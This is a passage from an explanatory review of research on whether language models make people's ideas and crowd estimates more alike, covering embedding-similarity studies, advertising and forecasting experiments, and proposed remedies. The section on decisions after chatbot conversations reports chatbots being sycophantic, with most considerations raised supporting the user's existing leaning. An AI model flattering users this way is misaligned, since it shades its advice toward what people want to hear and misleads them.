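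How much this similarity matters depends on whether people pool their ideas. If ten people each bring one idea to a meeting and four of them bring the same one, the group has seven ideas to choose from instead of ten. But someone who reads only one of the stories gets a better story and isn't affected by its similarity to the others.

### How alike the models' answers are

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) brought the second claim to prominence in *Artificial Hivemind*. They gave every model 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot users, such as writing a motto for a social media page, and collected 50 answers to each request. The study covers more than 70 models and gives detailed results for 25.

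To measure similarity, the researchers used software that turns a text into an embedding, a long list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar content. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 when they point in the same direction and close to 0 when the texts are unrelated. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from two different models had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models produced the same motto, word for word.

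For comparison, answers to different requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Some of the gap between those scores and 0.8 is to be expected, because two people describing an iPhone case will also write more similar texts than one person describing a phone case and another describing a religion.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, looked for a fairer comparison. They picked out pairs of answers from 43 of the original models that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as a metaphor of time as a river and one of time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them scored above 0.8, compared with about 61% of all pairs of answers to the same request. The models do repeat ideas, but much of the similarity comes from answering the same question. The current text of *Artificial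 Hivemind* says that its comparison with unrelated requests is not a matched baseline.

The two papers also disagree about the best-known example. When Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, a plot of the answers showed two groups, rivers and weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues read the answers from the 43 models and found a river in 90% of them and weaving in only 3%, with the rest scattered over many other comparisons. In 750 new answers from 15 models by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, 80.5% used a river. One dominant metaphor is less variety than two, so this corrects the description of the answers more than it eases the worry that models answer alike. But time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried.

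Neither paper shows that models are less varied than people. The comparison of time to a river goes back at least to Heraclitus, and people might choose it as often as models do. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot to find out, but they suspected that LLMs had written most of the supposedly human answers, so they did not use them.

### Advertisements by people and AI agents

Experiments that compare people with and without an AI avoid this problem because they have a human baseline. In October 2024, Ju and Aral randomly assigned 2,234 people to work with either another person or an AI agent running on GPT-4o (*Collaborating with AI Agents*, 2025). Each team had 40 minutes to produce as many advertisements as it could for a think tank's annual report. The agent could write, edit, chat, and choose or generate images, but only people could submit an ad.

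People with an AI partner submitted 50% more ads per person. Independent raters scored their text 0.32 points higher on a seven-point scale and their images 0.14 points lower.

To measure variety, Ju and Aral calculated how far each ad's text was from the average text in the same condition, where a larger distance means a more unusual ad. The distance was about 0.30 for human pairs and 0.094 lower, or nearly a third, for people working with AI. Some of this difference may reflect unfinished work, because human pairs more often left out parts of the text, such as the headline. An ad with a missing part is likely to be far from the average whether or not its idea is original.

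Variety was lower where people left more of the writing to the AI. Ju and Aral also report no loss of variety among people whose messages to the AI kept to the task. They didn't assign anyone to delegate or to write in a particular style, so people who work in these ways may differ in other respects.

Early in 2025, the researchers ran about 2,000 of the ads on the social network X, where users saw them 4.9 million times. On average, ads from the two kinds of team had similar click rates and costs per click. These averages don't show whether the loss of variety did any harm, because variety helps an advertiser who tries many ads and keeps the best one, or who wants to reach people with different tastes.

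### Similar texts and shared mistakes

Embeddings measure how much the ads resemble each other, but similar texts don't imply similar mistakes. If an AI gives two engineers almost identical, correct answers about whether a beam can carry a load, the similarity is close to 1 and nobody has made an error. Two reports in completely different words can rely on the same wrong figure. Text similarity therefore doesn't show whether a crowd's errors cancel, which its accuracy depends on.

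A wide spread of estimates doesn't guarantee that their errors will cancel out. If three people guess 110, 130 and 150 when the truth is 100, their guesses differ widely but are all too high, and so is their mean of 130. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) also distinguishes weakly correlated errors from mere spread. Conversely, if everyone moves to exactly 100, the spread disappears and the crowd is perfectly accurate.

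Models tend to be wrong together on questions with right answers, as the research on combining their answers found. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on rough numerical estimates, a task close to the guessing example. It found an average error correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 after limiting the influence of extreme values. At 0.65, the 15 models are equivalent to about one and a half independent judges.

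Research on human forecasters suggests that seeing each other's forecasts makes people's errors more alike than sharing the same training does. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) analysed data on 6,608 people from the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament. Forecasters who had received the same training were no more likely to be wrong together than those with different training. But among the 1,894 people who worked in 281 teams, teammates could see each other's forecasts and were wrong together 1.15 times as often as people on different teams. Team membership may not have been random, so something else about the teams could explain the difference. If the pattern carries over to AI, a chatbot that teaches everyone the same method would harm a crowd's judgment less than one that gives everyone the same forecast.

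### Decisions after talking to a chatbot

A chatbot may tell different people different things. Many models are sycophantic, meaning they tend to support whatever the user already thinks, and this could move people's judgments further apart.

In March 2026, Conlon and Schwardmann tested this with 1,510 people and 30 decisions, such as how much money to give a stranger, how to invest savings or how much tax someone owes. Each person made ten of the decisions. They first said which way they were leaning, then decided either right away or after chatting with GPT-4o or GPT-5.2 for a few minutes.

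The chatbot was sycophantic, and 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. Even so, the chats brought people's choices closer together. Without AI, the average choices of people who leaned in opposite directions were 1.03 standard deviations apart, and the chats reduced this gap by 0.22. Most of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had expected the gap to grow. A chatbot instructed to be even more supportive left the gap almost unchanged.

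This is a modest loss of variety. If half the people lean each way and those within each group differ as much as before, reducing the gap from 1.03 to 0.81 lowers total variance by about 10%.

Some of the convergence also came from better information. On tasks with a correct answer, the chats improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations, and opinions converged more when the chatbot mentioned a number close to the correct answer. People also became more confident in their decisions. Some questions, such as how much to give a stranger, have no correct answer, so convergence on them is neither an improvement nor an error.

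### Forecasts and the accuracy of the crowd

Testing the fourth claim requires scoring the crowd's combined answer as well as its members' answers. Schoenegger, Park and colleagues did this in *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024) with 991 people who forecast six quantities. One group could consult GPT-4 Turbo, instructed to follow good forecasting practice. A second group could consult the same model, instructed to be overconfident and to ignore how often similar events had happened. The control group had a weaker model that gave no forecasts, so the study doesn't compare AI assistance with people working alone.

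The next table shows error scores, where lower is better. The crowd's forecast is the median.

| | Control | Careful AI | Misleading AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals, all six questions | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Crowd, all six questions | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Individuals, without question 3 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Crowd, without question 3 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.28 |

The last two rows match the guessing example. The misleading AI made individuals more accurate but the crowd much less accurate, as the answer of 110 did, while the careful AI made both more accurate, as the answer of 102 did.

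This pattern appears only when one question is dropped, which the researchers decided to do after seeing the data. In their planned analysis, the crowd using the misleading AI was the most accurate. Judging from the averages in the table, the median error on question 3 alone was about 1.1 with the misleading AI and 2.6 in the other two groups. When asked directly, the misleading AI gave a forecast for this question that was 57% too high, while the careful AI's was 49% too low. If people were also guessing too low, the misleading AI may have helped for the same reason that an answer of 90 helped the crowd whose mean was 105.

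Schoenegger and colleagues reasonably conclude that their data show no clear effect on the crowd. Averaging over people does not remove an AI's error on a particular question, so in an experiment like this, having many questions matters more than having many people.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* looks for the same effect outside the laboratory, on the forecasting website Metaculus. It follows 179 questions that were open both before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The crowd's forecasts moved towards what LLMs predict, but no more than one would expect if people and models were both becoming more accurate.

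This is weak evidence that AI had no influence. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. The crowd's later forecast was from early 2023, but the LLM forecasts came from newer models that nobody could have consulted then. The study also found no change in the variance of the crowd's forecasts, but this seems to be the variance across questions, which is a poor measure of how much individual forecasters disagreed.

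The same paper has some evidence on whether models and people share biases. It sorted questions into five subjects and compared how much people and models overestimated the chance of a "yes" in each. Before ChatGPT, their overestimates had a correlation of 0.87 across the subjects. For example, both put the chances of technological events about 25 percentage points too high. Five subjects are very few, and the correlation disappeared in later questions. But if models have learned people's biases from human writing, consulting models will do little to correct those biases, as in the case where the crowd's squared error fell only from 104 to 101.

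Together, these experiments support the third claim better than the fourth. People move towards what an AI tells them, and their ideas become more alike. Whether a crowd's estimates get worse depends on the AI's errors, and nobody has yet tested enough questions to say how often that happens. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) points out that, even for creative work, earlier studies covered only a few fixed combinations of AI, task and users.

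### Using different models

If a shared model causes the problem, people could use different ones, and some results are encouraging. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) reports that discussion between different models improves their forecasts, while discussion between copies of the same model does not. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) reports that weaker models can add a good deal to a combined forecast if they are different enough. In Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment with panels of three AIs, people improved on their first predictions in all three tasks even when the AIs disagreed.

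Other results suggest that the gains will be small. The 15 models in the estimation study were not detectably more alike within a family than between families, so switching to another company's model may bring little independence. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), which covers a forecasting tournament about new ventures, combined the top three models, all 20 models, the human evaluators, and everyone together. Every combination did worse than the best single model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. (The best model is easier to name after the results are in, so this comparison is somewhat harsh.)

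These tests all measure the accuracy of a combined answer. They don't show whether people who each use a different model end up with more varied ideas than people who share one. Jiang and colleagues found similarities between models, which give some reason to doubt that they do.

### Varying the prompt

Rewording a request is easier than changing models. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for metaphors on 12 topics, using a plain request and five rewordings. In one rewording, they told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. In another, they told it to work out what most models would write and then do something different.

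The poet instruction increased variety from 44 to 120 on one measure of how many directions the embeddings spread in. Under the strongest rewordings, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that a model could sort by idea. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to about 4, which could easily be chance, and the share of answers the model could not sort doubled to around 40%. Much of the new variety may therefore be in the wording.

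These rewordings were also the same for every model. If a company added the poet instruction to its chatbot for everyone, users might get fewer river images but still all get the same few startling ones.

### Starting with people's own answers

People can also do part of the work before the AI does. In *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* (2024), GPT-4o sorted stories into nine genres. When people helped find ideas and outline the plot, the stories' genres were not significantly more alike than those of stories written without AI. Genre is a coarse measure, though, since two romances can differ a lot or hardly at all. Ju and Aral suggest that teams brainstorm without AI and then use it to carry out the ideas, but they did not test this.

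For estimates, the equivalent is to record everyone's answer before anyone sees the AI's. Berger and colleagues' tie-breaking method does this and performed better than showing people the AI's advice, but the comparison used only one or two people per question.

Collecting answers first also lets a group decide how much weight to give the AI. When 100 people each move halfway towards an AI's answer, the AI has half the weight in their average. If they answer first and then add the AI as one more judge, it has about 1%. In the earlier example, where people are typically off by 20 and the AI by 10, the best weight for the AI is about 4%. Adding it as one more judge gives a squared error of 3.9, which is almost the lowest possible, compared with 26 when everyone moves halfway. With a much better AI, the best weight would be higher. A group that had kept its members' original answers could work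 out that weight using questions whose correct answers it had since learned.
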